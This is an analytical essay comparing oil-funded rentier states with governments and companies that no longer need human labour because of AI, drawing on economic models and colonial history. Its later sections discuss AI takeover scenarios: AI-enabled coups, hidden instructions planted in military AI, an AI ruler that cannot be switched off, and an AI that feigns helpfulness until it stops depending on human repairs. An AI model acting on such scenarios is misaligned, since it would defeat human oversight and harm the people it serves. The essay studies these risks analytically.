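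Money also limits what these rulers can provide. In *The Twilight of Oil in an Age of Uncertainty*, Muasher et al. (2026) expect oil and gas revenue to fall over the medium to long term, until exporters can no longer provide government jobs for their growing workforces. The war has made the short-term outlook less clear. Saudi revenue is above prewar estimates because prices have risen, but Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead* that spending will rise faster than revenue.

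Bahrain has much less room to spend. Early in 2026 it announced spending cuts, higher taxes and more help for poor families, but the war disrupted the plan. AGSI's *Bahrain’s Familiar Economic Predicament* puts government debt at 162.8 per cent of GDP and predicts that Bahrain's richer neighbours will come to its aid, as they did in 2018 with 10 billion dollars. That aid may let Bahrain's rulers put off a harder bargain with their citizens, though they would have to satisfy the neighbours instead.

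## Would governments and companies that run on AI behave like oil states?

Gulf rulers need little work or tax from their citizens, but they still need soldiers, officials and a population that won't revolt. Several recent works argue that AI could free rulers and companies from all of these needs. In these scenarios, people are still in charge, and they own the AI as they might own an oilfield.

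### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the comparison with oil most directly in *The Intelligence Curse*, an April 2025 essay series. They start from a premise close to the one behind selectorate theory and rentier state theory, that states and companies look after people who make them money or who can remove them from power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools because educated people produce more, and a software company gives its programmers free meals because a rival might hire them.

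The next premise is that AI will be able to do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person. Companies would then have no reason to employ people. Governments would get their revenue by taxing the companies that make and use AI, and those companies would trade mostly with one another.

A common objection is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human to do them. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine reply that someone still has to pay the teacher. A government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no financial reason to fund schools, and parents without an income can't pay fees.

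Drago and Laine conclude that companies would dismiss their workers, governments would cut spending on them, and most people would depend on charity. A government could tax AI companies to give everyone a basic income, but it might fall behind rival states that let their companies invest the money. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme scenario, not a forecast, in which elites also have no incentive to support a basic income once they no longer depend on workers.

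### Stronger than oil?

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil gives a government another source of income, but the government still needs people to manage the industry, run the ministries and serve in the army. AI and robots could do all of that work, and they would keep improving. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out or the world stops buying it. AI doesn't run out, so its owners would have less reason to make people productive again.

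In McGuire and Olson's model of a ruler who lives on a share of his people's output, oil income alone doesn't reduce the ruler's spending on public goods, because a school that costs 1 and brings in 2 in tax is still worth building. But AI could reduce the tax that the school brings in, which would weaken the ruler's reason to build it.

Suppose competition from AI cuts the value of what people produce to a tenth, so that output is 2√G instead of 20√G, where G is spending on public goods. The ruler still takes half. He now stops spending when

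0.5/√G = 1,

which gives G = 0.25 instead of 25. A tenfold fall in the value of people's work has cut his spending a hundredfold. The numbers are invented, but they show that the financial argument for neglect, which was weak for oil, is much stronger for a technology that replaces people.

The argument depends on people's work losing most of its value, but partial automation might raise its value instead. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model an economy in which AI takes over some tasks and people do the rest. In their main version, wages rise even though workers receive a smaller share of total income, so each worker would bring in more tax than before. Wages fall only in a version where the amount of capital can't grow.

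### Could people still revolt?

Eibl and Hertog found that oil-rich rulers became more generous when an organised movement threatened to overthrow them. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that it would help people much in an AI economy. They argue that a ruler who gives in to a threat still has an incentive to neglect his people, and could return to repression later. Oman is some evidence against this, since its government kept providing generous public services for decades after the rebels were gone.

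Their stronger objection is that AI could make revolt hopeless. Surveillance might detect nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat an armed uprising. This would also weaken the lock-in that seems to have protected Omani welfare, because a ruler can close a hospital with little fear if nobody can organise against him.

In Ali and Elbadawi's model, the elite spends on people only what they could expect to gain from a revolt. That was 30 when the rent was 100 and a revolt had a 30 per cent chance of success. Suppose AI raises the rent to 1,000. People then get more than before only if a revolt's chance of success stays above 3 per cent. At 3 per cent they still get 30, which is a much smaller share of the rent, and at 0.1 per cent they get 1.

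### Taxes, soldiers and judges

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken three ties between states and citizens, namely tax revenue, the security forces and the legal system. They don't assume that anyone plans to seize power. Governments would adopt AI because it made administration cheaper and rival states were adopting it too. A properly controlled AI official would also take no bribes and build no power base of its own. Citizens might get better services and less crime while losing influence over the state.

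On taxes, their argument resembles Drago and Laine's. The security forces also restrain a government. It can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or let others do so. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders. AI could replace many of them and help the government stop protests before they grow.

The legal system matters because people write, interpret and enforce the law, and citizens can use it against the state. If AI systems drafted the laws and decided the cases, the law might become too complicated for anyone to challenge without another AI. This argument is more speculative, and human involvement offers only limited protection, since a government run by people carried out Kuwait's mass revocations of citizenship.

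Oil states provide no precedent for the loss of the second tie, because every oil ruler has needed people to bear arms for him. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, focuses on this change in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Today even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who might refuse to cooperate. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people with systems loyal to one person, and that he could then replace even the allies who helped him take power.

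In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because of tension with a rival. The designers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders, including ones that could help him stage a coup.

Drago and Laine cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, for a much older example of weapons changing who mattered. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite who fought from chariots. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons could make large numbers of people unnecessary in war again.

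Selectorate theory suggests that a dictator who replaced his supporters with machines would gain more safety than money. In the cash-only version of the model, a ruler with 5 supporters in a selectorate of 1,000 already keeps 99.5 of a budget of 100, so replacing all 5 would gain him only another 0.5. But he would have no supporters left to desert him, and he could give orders that human supporters would have refused.

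A ruler with autonomous military forces would probably still need a few people. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, points out that these forces require supply chains, maintenance and organisation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that insiders could plant hidden instructions in military AI, or attackers could take control of it. He might therefore depend less on his generals and more on his engineers. That would do little for everyone else, because he could pay a few engineers very well without providing any public goods.

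Forethought expects some pressure to make AI systems follow the law, so it doesn't expect them to obey leaders blindly by default. It recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. In selectorate terms, these rules would keep the winning coalition from shrinking to one person. Rulers have always had a reason to seek other people's cooperation because their soldiers were human, but with AI soldiers someone would have to design that need into the system and defend it.

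### Elections that decide little

Voters could keep the right to vote but lose most of their influence. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described how this might happen in the United States.

In her scenario, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly rely on AI systems run by big technology companies and biased in those companies' favour. Nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best benefits. They are getting richer and happily go along with this. Meanwhile, oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what people believe.

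Hadshar describes people who are comfortable but have no say in the decisions that matter most. This is much closer to mass co-optation in the Gulf than to neglect in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine make similar predictions about power, but they expect most people to become poor because nobody needs them.

Hadshar doesn't think the outcome is certain. AI might also help ordinary people coordinate, which could make a majority more powerful. She also said she would not worry about extreme concentration of power if AI became no more capable than it was when she spoke.

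### Do most Omanis live in abject poverty?

Some of this literature describes oil states inaccurately. For example, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in a position paper on taxing AI, write that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, "yet most of their citizens live in abject poverty". They use this claim to suggest what might happen when governments live on taxes from AI.

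The claim is false for Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income and where child mortality had fallen to 9 per thousand births by 2010. It is also false for Saudi Arabia, another high-income country, where citizens have free schools and hospitals and many have government jobs. Some Saudis are poor, and many migrant workers there earn very little, but most citizens do not live in abject poverty.

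The claim has been close to the truth for Venezuela. ENCOVI, a household survey run by Venezuelan universities, estimated that about three quarters of the population lived in extreme poverty in 2021, and considerably fewer in later years. But this poverty followed an economic collapse in which the country lost much of its oil income, so it is weak evidence about how a government behaves when it has plenty of oil money.

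The three countries also appear in *The Intelligence Curse*'s list of rentier states, which includes Norway. Drago and Laine don't claim that most people in all of these states are poor, and they quote the figures on Oman's falling child mortality. But they say Norway gets most of its earnings from resources, and later put oil's share of its state revenue at about 30 per cent.

Drago and Laine's main example of the resource curse is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has an estimated $24 trillion worth of minerals in the ground and where 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But minerals in the ground provide no revenue, so their value doesn't show how much a ruler can do without taxpayers. The World Bank passage they quote emphasises conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

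The richest oil states are a better guide to a very profitable AI industry, and their example is less alarming for living standards. The Gulf monarchies have shared money generously with their citizens but have shared much less power, as in Hadshar's scenario. Their rulers still have some reason to fear their people, though, and AI might change that.

### Is AI like an oilfield?

AI companies look less like rentiers than oilfield owners do, because they have to keep investing in new models. An AI model loses much of its value when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one, whereas an oilfield remains valuable for decades with little more than maintenance.

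A barrel of oil that costs 20 dollars to extract and sells for 70 yields a rent of 50. If an AI company sells a service for 70 dollars but spends 65 on computing power and work on the next model, the rent is only 5. Strong competition could push the rent to zero, and most of the benefit would go to customers through low prices.

Competition might not protect workers, though. A company with little profit has even more reason to replace expensive employees and less money to spend on anyone it doesn't need. The rents might also move to the owners of chips, land and power stations, which Drago and Laine expect to remain valuable. So the objection weakens the claim that AI companies will become rentiers more than it weakens the claim that they will stop needing people.

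Another difference is that governments own most oilfields but not most AI companies. Under Beblawi's definition, a rentier state receives its rent directly and from abroad. AI revenue goes to companies first, and many of their customers are at home. Andersen and Ross found that oil did little to protect autocrats when foreign companies kept most of the profits. If AI companies can keep or hide most of their profits, a government will still need other taxpayers. It may also have to bargain with a few very large companies, as European kings bargained with their bankers.

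Countries without AI companies could be worse off. Bastani and colleagues find that if foreigners own the capital that does the automated work, the profits can escape both the capital tax and the consumption tax. The government then collects little of what AI earns, and its deficit can grow even if it doesn't expand public services.

The resource curse is disputed, which limits how much anyone can infer from it. The strongest evidence is that oil helps autocrats keep power. The evidence that it harms democracies or makes governments provide less is much weaker. AI revenue might therefore strengthen existing dictatorships, but oil states don't show that it would make a democracy abandon its welfare state. Drago and Laine can reply that AI would make people's work less valuable, which oil doesn't. That difference is a good reason to expect AI to have a stronger effect, but it also makes the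 evidence from oil less relevant.

### Could voters claim a share in time?

Norway had well-established democratic institutions before it found oil, and its voters have kept control of the money. People in today's democracies still have jobs, votes and the ability to strike, so they could perhaps secure a share of AI income before they lose that leverage.

Irwin and colleagues propose one way to collect it, a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that companies use to set prices. With a 10 per cent tax, a company would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The tax would apply only to use by final consumers, not to a chatbot that one business sold to another. Governments would collect the tax where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would get some revenue too. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such laws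 before they lose the incentive to do so.

A token tax would raise money, but it would not make a government need its citizens again. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, the government would look more like a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that redistribution in general could make up for lost wages, but that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them.

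Drago and Laine accept that an abundant economy might leave people materially comfortable even if they had no power. They doubt this would be stable, because greed and competition between states don't stop at a particular level of wealth. But the richer the economy, the smaller the share needed to keep everyone comfortable, and taking away an established benefit is politically harder than never introducing it.

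An early share would therefore be worth having, but its safety would depend on whether voters could still remove a government that took it away. Norway's example doesn't show whether they could, because its government still needs its people's work and taxes.

### How much do governments still need people?

Governments still depend heavily on people's work. Labour's share of income in the United States has been about 60 per cent for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute, cited in Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, found that labour income was falling steadily as a share of GDP while productivity gains went to corporate profits. If this continues, workers will lose some leverage, but most remain necessary for now.

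The number of people who use AI at work is a poor measure of lost leverage. An accountant who uses AI to handle twice as many clients may earn more and pay more tax. She loses leverage when the firm can serve those clients without her. Irwin and colleagues cite early evidence from 2025 that AI was hurting the job prospects of people starting out in exposed occupations, but not those of experienced workers.

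Drago and Laine argue that the intelligence curse is taking hold when government revenues start to look more like those of resource states. They put the resource share of revenue at about a third in the Congo and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, and most of the companies paying them still relied on human workers.

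AI could make governments poorer before it makes them independent. Bastani and colleagues explain why with a simple equation. Let s be labour's share of income, and let governments tax labour at rate τ_L and capital at rate τ_K. Revenue from the two, as a share of total income, is

τ_L s + τ_K(1 − s).

EU countries generally tax labour more than capital. If the tax rates were 40 per cent on labour and 20 per cent on capital, a fall in labour's share of income from 60 per cent to 55 per cent would cost the government 1 per cent of total income. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario for the EU, AI takes over another 5 per cent of tasks in private industry and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, but the government deficit rises by nearly 1 per cent of total income if public services keep up with demand.

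Deficits in the Netherlands and Luxembourg grow less than a third as much as those in Greece and Slovakia. If governments hold public services at their old level, the deficit shrinks instead. This is a scenario based on 2023 data, not a measurement of what AI has done. In it, governments start with a larger economy and a tighter budget, whereas an oil boom starts with a windfall. They would have to tax capital more, raise more revenue from citizens or let public services shrink relative to the economy.

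ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) argues that such worries are overstated, because displaced workers will probably find other jobs. But Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone does, and the tax base still weakens. ITIF is on firmer ground in arguing that only a dramatic and lasting fall in labour's share would destroy the tax base. A formula that Irwin and colleagues take from earlier research gives the most a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

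s/(1 + εs),

where ε measures how far the taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP when labour's share is 60 per cent, and still 40 per cent when the share is 50. It falls below 10 per cent only when labour's share is close to 10 per cent.

Governments also still need people to staff their armies and ministries, though they have begun to automate some of the work. The post *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a Carnegie Endowment count of at least 75 countries, out of 176, that were using AI for surveillance by 2019. It also cites the US military's Replicator programme, which set out to field thousands of autonomous systems. Such technology lets a government watch more people and fight with fewer soldiers, but no country has yet replaced its army with it. As of December 2026, the intelligence curse remains mostly a forecast about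 what governments would do with more capable AI.

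## Does the comparison hold when the AI itself is the ruler?

In the last section's scenarios, people owned the AI as a ruler might own an oilfield. This section considers an AI that holds power itself and that nobody can give orders to or switch off. No such AI exists, but a few economists and philosophers have modelled how one might treat people. Saying that an AI "wants" something here means only that it acts to get it.

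### A ruler without supporters

An AI that ran its own army, police and power stations would need no human supporters. In selectorate theory's terms, the size of its winning coalition, W, would be zero, and no human defection could remove it. Forethought adds that strikes might lose their force, because AI workers could replace the strikers.

The size of the selectorate would stop mattering as well. W/S is zero whether the AI lets everybody vote or nobody.

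At this limit, selectorate theory makes no prediction about how the AI would treat people, not even that it would neglect them. In the earlier example, a leader with 500 supporters had to provide clean water or lose office. An AI with no supporters would be equally safe whether or not it provided the water, so the choice would depend on its own aims. Rulers with small coalitions already have much of this freedom.

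The AI might still depend on other AI systems, such as those that run its data centres. W would then be above zero again, but people wouldn't necessarily benefit. A ruler who has to please a million machines has a reason to provide goods that machines share, such as electricity. People outside the coalition would benefit only where their interests were hard to separate from the machines'. This is a more extreme form of Arena and Nicoletti's point about club goods.

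In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, tax revenue gives even a ruler with hardly any supporters a reason to provide some public goods. For an AI ruler, that reason would depend on how much people could still produce.

### When people's work is worth little

In the revenue model, suppose people produce a√G, where a is their productivity and G is the ruler's spending on public goods. A ruler who takes a share t of output stops spending when

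ta/(2√G) = 1, which gives G = (ta/2)².

Spending therefore falls with the square of productivity. When t is 0.5, lowering a from 20 to 2 cuts G from 25 to 0.25, as in the last section. The table also shows how this affects the people and the ruler. Its last column shows what a ruler could get by choosing the most productive level of public goods and taking everything people made.

| Productivity (a) | Spending on public goods | People keep | Ruler gains | Ruler gains by taking everything |
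|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 10 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

Now suppose the land and energy these people use would be worth 10 to the ruler if it had both to itself. When a is 20, the people are worth more to the ruler than the land and energy they use. When a is 10, taxing them brings in less than the land and energy would. When a is 5, they cost more than they bring in, even if the ruler leaves them nothing.

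Olson compares a ruler who lives on taxes to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. But a rancher keeps cattle only while they earn him more than some other use of the pasture. Similarly, Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to take slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile.

Oil never pushed people towards the bottom of this table, because they could still do the same work as before. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a technology that replaces human labour and thought, which could reduce that ability itself.

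### Trading with a stronger party

Thompson (2026) is more hopeful in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines an AI far more capable than people that gives no weight to their welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people have. He then removes people's protections from this scenario one at a time.

At first, people can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI would prefer to steal without being punished, but it would rather pay than be punished for stealing, so it trades as long as the threat is credible. People will carry out the threat only if punishing a theft harms them less than tolerating it, so they may leave small thefts unpunished.

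Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, and that people can move. If it takes everything, they will take their skills to a rival. It may therefore take only part of what they make, which Thompson calls skimming. Let P be what it gets by taking everything once, q what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T what it gets in each period by skimming. If δ is the weight it puts on the next period, it skims when

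δ(P − q) ≥ P − T.

Suppose the AI could take 100 now and 20 a year afterwards, or skim 50 every year. The condition for skimming becomes 80δ ≥ 50, so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.625. People also need somewhere better to go, and Thompson assumes that the rival would take less from them, perhaps because it has less use for zinc or is more benevolent.

In Thompson's third case, people have nowhere to go. The AI is Olson's stationary bandit, and the same condition applies, because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, since backups could keep it running indefinitely. It might commit to a fixed tax to get people to produce more.

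In the last case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect what people could produce later. Thompson borrows a solution from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. An AI that wants more zinc then has to pay people in advance, and they work off the debt.

Whether the AI pays people depends on how patient it is. If the zinc is worth 40 to it on delivery, and its best alternative is to ignore people and do something worth 30 now, it pays them when it values a later unit at least 0.75 times as much as a present one. Otherwise it leaves them at subsistence.

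Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three things at once. People can't punish the AI, they can't escape it, and it is impatient.

### What if the AI can make its own zinc?

In all four cases, people have or can make something the AI wants. Thompson defends this assumption with the economic idea of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at making zinc and still leave the job to them, because its computing power is more valuable for harder problems, such as interstellar engineering.

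Comparative advantage can explain why an AI would trade with people, but it doesn't guarantee that their work is worth much. In the bottom row of the table, people still bring the ruler 0.25. If the land and energy they use are worth 10 to the ruler, that 0.25 doesn't give it enough reason to keep them alive.

Suppose the AI's robots can make as much zinc as people do without taking resources from its other work. Its income then no longer falls after it has taken everything, so q equals P. With P at 100 and T at 50, the condition for restraint becomes

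δ × 0 ≥ 50,

which no amount of patience can satisfy. More generally, restraint can pay only if T is larger than q, meaning that the AI gets more by taxing people than by plundering them once and carrying on without them.

Competition also stops helping, because rivals won't try to attract people whose work they don't want. A benevolent rival might still take them in, but then its benevolence, rather than competition, would be protecting them. Trade on credit doesn't protect them either, because people can't threaten an AI by refusing to do work it doesn't need. As Thompson points out, an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made yet, but it can take land, sunlight and ore, which exist whether people work or not.

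Punishment is the part of the comparison that holds best for an AI ruler. The threat of cutting off its electricity could deter an AI from stealing land as well as zinc. But people can no longer punish an AI this way if nobody can switch it off.

Thompson also considers an AI whose activities harm people as a side effect. He suggests that those people might bribe it to do less harm, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to do so. They would still need to offer something the AI couldn't make itself or take from them.

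The standard bargaining model of war leads to a similar difficulty. Suppose two sides dispute some resources, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that. Now suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1 per cent. The AI expects about 98 per cent from fighting, so it would leave people at most about 2 per cent in a deal.

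Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to AI systems of roughly human power. He excludes much stronger systems because strategic models of conflict don't apply when one side is so much more powerful than the other. Even between near equals, he argues, a deal is hard to trust when one side is getting stronger, because that side can demand better terms later. He recommends more trade between people and AI systems, since trade makes peace more valuable to both. This supports Thompson's view only as long as people have something to sell.

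### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao show how helpful behaviour might spread among AI systems even if none of them calculates what people are worth to it. In their model, the AI systems that produce the most copies become the most common, as in natural selection. A lineage is a group of copies with the same design and infrastructure, like the copies of one company's model. In each cycle of training and deployment, a copy can either use all its resources to replicate or give up a fraction c of them to help people.

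If helpful AI systems make people richer or more capable, people can support more AI systems of every kind, including lineages that never help. Dependence on people is therefore not enough to make helpfulness spread. People also have to do more for helpful lineages than for others.

In the model, AIs may still need people to repair them. All the copies in a lineage may break down together because they share software and data centres, and people then choose which ones to restore. If people favour copies that have helped them, a lineage with some helpful copies can survive a failure that would wipe out a lineage of only selfish ones. Growth compounds from one cycle to the next, so a single wipe-out erases all earlier growth, and the resources spent on helping people act as insurance against that loss.

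Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle. Let s be the accuracy with which people direct repairs to helpful copies, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Let h be the AI's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it. If repair is the only reward for helping, natural selection favours lineages in which the share of helpful behaviour is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1),

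or zero if this is negative. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what the lineage can get without paying for it, either because people repair selfish copies by mistake or because the AI repairs itself.

For an illustration in which p is 2 per cent and c is 10 per cent, the formula gives the following shares.

| Accuracy of human repairs (s) | AI can't restore itself | AI has a tenth of human capacity | AI has a fifth of human capacity |
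|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, selection favours no helpfulness at all if people's accuracy is below about 86 per cent, even among AI systems that can't restore themselves. It also favours none if the AI's capacity to restore itself reaches about 20 per cent of people's, even when people never make a mistake. People could therefore lose this kind of leverage while still doing most of the repairs.

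### How autonomy removes the effect

A lineage can also invest in its own repair capacity. In the same example, a lineage gets up to ten units of extra repair for each unit of resources it gives up to help people. If investing in its own capacity yields more than that, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether. The change is abrupt because both options provide the same protection, so a lineage does best by using only the one that yields more per unit of resources.

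Autonomy can also grow without better technology. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of repair work. If the number of AI systems grows tenfold, each gets a tenth as much human help, so h rises from, say, 0.02 to 0.2, and the reason to help people almost disappears. This loss becomes permanent if the AI population can keep growing without human repairs.

People may weaken the incentive themselves, because finding out which AI systems have been helpful takes effort, while everyone may benefit from helpful AI. Lo and Zhao show that if the benefits are shared equally, natural selection among people favours those who leave the checking to others.

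Selection may favour some helpfulness, but not enough for people to thrive. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, people need about 32 per cent of AI behaviour to be helpful to thrive alongside a large AI population, but selection favours only 20 per cent, so the human population shrinks. Because these AI systems can't restore themselves, their numbers collapse too, and people recover. The AI systems' dependence on people protects people here, even though it doesn't make the systems helpful enough.

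In another set of simulations, the AI systems can restore themselves. Helpfulness starts below the required level, but it rises if the human population grows and can do more repairs. The outcome then depends partly on when the shared failures happen. In 52 per cent of 1,000 runs from the same starting point, helpfulness reached the required level within ten human generations.

Lo and Zhao treat their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. Their model also leaves out AI systems that plan ahead and the companies that now decide which models to copy. A system that foresaw its own independence might help people until it no longer needed repairs, and people could not tell it apart from a system that meant to go on helping.

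### Where the comparison with human rulers breaks

*Liberty by Design*, an essay on automated institutions, says that most human soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians. An AI ruler with its own machines would not face such refusals, so it could probably treat people worse than the record of human rulers suggests.

An AI that keeps copies of itself in many places might also be impossible to overthrow, whether by revolt or by a palace coup like the one in Oman. If so, the generosity of the Gulf monarchies is a poor guide to how it would treat citizens, because much of that generosity seems to depend on the possibility of revolt.

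Human rulers also die. Olson argues that a ruler who expects a short reign will seize property instead of waiting to tax it, and that uncertain successions help explain why autocracies rarely prosper for more than a generation. An AI that expected to rule indefinitely would have more reason than a king to invest in productive people. But if those people stopped being productive, they couldn't wait for the AI to die and a better ruler to replace it.

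A human dictator who lets the air get polluted has to breathe it himself, and epidemics can reach his children. An AI doesn't need clean air or vaccines, so it would lack even these selfish reasons for providing public goods.

A human ruler can feel sympathy for other people, which an AI may lack. But Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that people willing to seize power are probably less kind than average and more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. An AI's aims come from training, and its developers can choose the training data and monitor its behaviour, whereas no one designs a dictator this way. In these respects, the history of human rulers could make an AI ruler look worse than it would be.

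This argument is weaker for an AI that seizes power against its developers' wishes, because the seizure suggests that its training failed. The training might have given it good aims but no aversion to taking power. Or, as *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* acknowledges, the AI's aims might be so alien that it would do nothing of value. If people deliberately gave an AI power, there would be less evidence that its training had failed, though they could still be wrong about its aims.

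### Would an AI that cared about people stop?

The human rulers in the evidence wanted to keep power. Leopold II treated Belgians better than he treated the Congolese, and the threat of revolution was one reason Oman spent oil money on schools. Such cases support the claim that a ruler who wants power and wealth will usually do less for people when he no longer needs them. They can't show that a ruler who values people for their own sake would do the same, because the models leave out that motive and few of these rulers seem to have had much of it.

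A small change to the revenue model shows the difference. Suppose an AI has plenty of its own income and spends x of it on people. It gains nothing in return, but their welfare is worth v√x to it. It stops spending when

v/(2√x) = 1, which gives x = v²/4.

The AI spends 100 if v is 20 and nothing if v is zero. People's productivity doesn't appear in the formula, so the AI would spend the same amount even if they could produce nothing. No longer needing people removes one reason to look after them, but it doesn't change v.

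Competition might still make such concern rare. Suppose, in Lo and Zhao's model, that helping people reduces an AI's growth by 5 per cent in each cycle, and that people repair all AI systems alike. After 50 cycles, the ratio of helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value. This happens even if no helpful system becomes selfish, because the selfish ones grow faster.

An AI without rivals would not face this pressure. In Thompson's cases, people are worse off under a single AI than under several competing ones, because they have nowhere else to go. But if the AI valued people for their own sake, having no rivals could make it easier to keep looking after them.

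## Are there closer human precedents than the oil state?

Unlike the AI ruler in the last section, an oil ruler still needs soldiers, can be overthrown and rarely wants the land his people live on.

A closer precedent would have four features. One side would be so much stronger that the other couldn't force it to do anything. The stronger side would no longer need the weaker one, or would never have needed it. Both would want the same resources. And someone would have recorded what happened to the weaker side, measured in deaths, votes or days of forced work. Cases where the stronger side stopped needing the weaker one are the most informative, because one can compare how it behaved before and after.

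### Land without labour

Colonisers have wanted land, labour or both from the peoples they conquered. Wolfe (2013) argues in *The Settler Complex* that settlers wanted the land above all. They usually tried to make native people work for them, but outside a few industries they soon gave up. Native workers could escape to friends nearby, and many died of diseases the settlers had brought. It also made little sense for settlers to rely on people they were trying to get rid of. They brought in slaves, convicts or indentured labourers instead.

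In the early nineteenth century, the US government forced some 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws off their land in the South to make way for white settlement and cotton. Planters moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people onto the land. The enslaved population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, although legal imports had ended in 1808. The 1900 census counted fewer than 250,000 Native Americans in the whole country. Disease accounts for much of that low figure, so the removals, which a government ordered, are clearer evidence of what settlers did to people they had no use for.

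Spain needed native labour in the Andes and took it by force. From 1573 to 1812 it made more than 200 communities send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. The economist Melissa Dell compared districts on either side of the system's old boundary and found that, some two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary still consumed about a quarter less than those outside.

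Colonisers could use people's labour more easily when those people were far from home and had less chance of escape. Wolfe notes that settlers in Fiji dismissed Fijians as useless workers and replaced them with South Asians, while planters in Queensland put transported Fijians to work on sugar plantations.

Historians have several objections to the distinction between colonies that wanted land and colonies that wanted labour. Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, points out that settlers often exploited native workers, and that colonial officials often killed people whose labour they might have used. Researchers in Wolfe's tradition also tend to count a place as a settler colony only if settlers became the majority and gained independence, as in Australia or the United States. This definition leaves out Algeria and Kenya. It also comes close to assuming the conclusion that settler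 colonies eliminate native people, since settlers are more likely to become a majority where they have removed or killed the native population.

Englert adds that some colonies moved from exploiting native people to eliminating them, or the reverse. According to *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (Developing Economics, 2020), settler workers often campaigned for harsher exclusion of native people because they wanted a larger share of what the colony took. A settler employer might therefore need native workers whom his settler employees wanted removed.

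### "Necessary labour material"

In German South West Africa, now Namibia, officials argued openly about whether they needed the people they were fighting. The Herero, a cattle-herding people of 70,000 to 80,000, went to war in January 1904 after years of fraud, violence and land seizures by settlers. Zimmerer (2024), in *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*, describes how the governor, Theodor Leutwein, opposed calls to annihilate them, arguing that the colony needed them as cattle breeders and "particularly as labourers". Leutwein still wanted to destroy their political life and confine them to reservations barely large enough to live on.

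General Lothar von Trotha, who took over the war, disagreed. In a journal entry quoted by the newspaper The Namibian, he noted that the governor regarded the Herero as "necessary labour material". Trotha thought the nation should be annihilated or driven out of the country. His troops pursued the Herero into a desert, where thousands died of thirst. Leutwein later complained that the war had destroyed two thirds of the African workforce and all the cattle, two of the three pillars of the colony's economy. By one estimate, at least 80 per cent of the Herero had died by 1908.

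Most survivors who remained in the colony were women and children, and the Germans held them in camps as forced labourers. After the war, officials tried to register every African and assign them to work wherever the economy needed them. Zimmerer's *Planning Frenzy* (2024) argues that people's economic value to the occupiers determined their right to live.

Being needed protects people only if someone who needs them can stop the killing. The colony needed Herero labour throughout the war, but it was the settlers and the governor who would suffer from losing it, and Trotha commanded the troops.

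### When scarce workers become serfs

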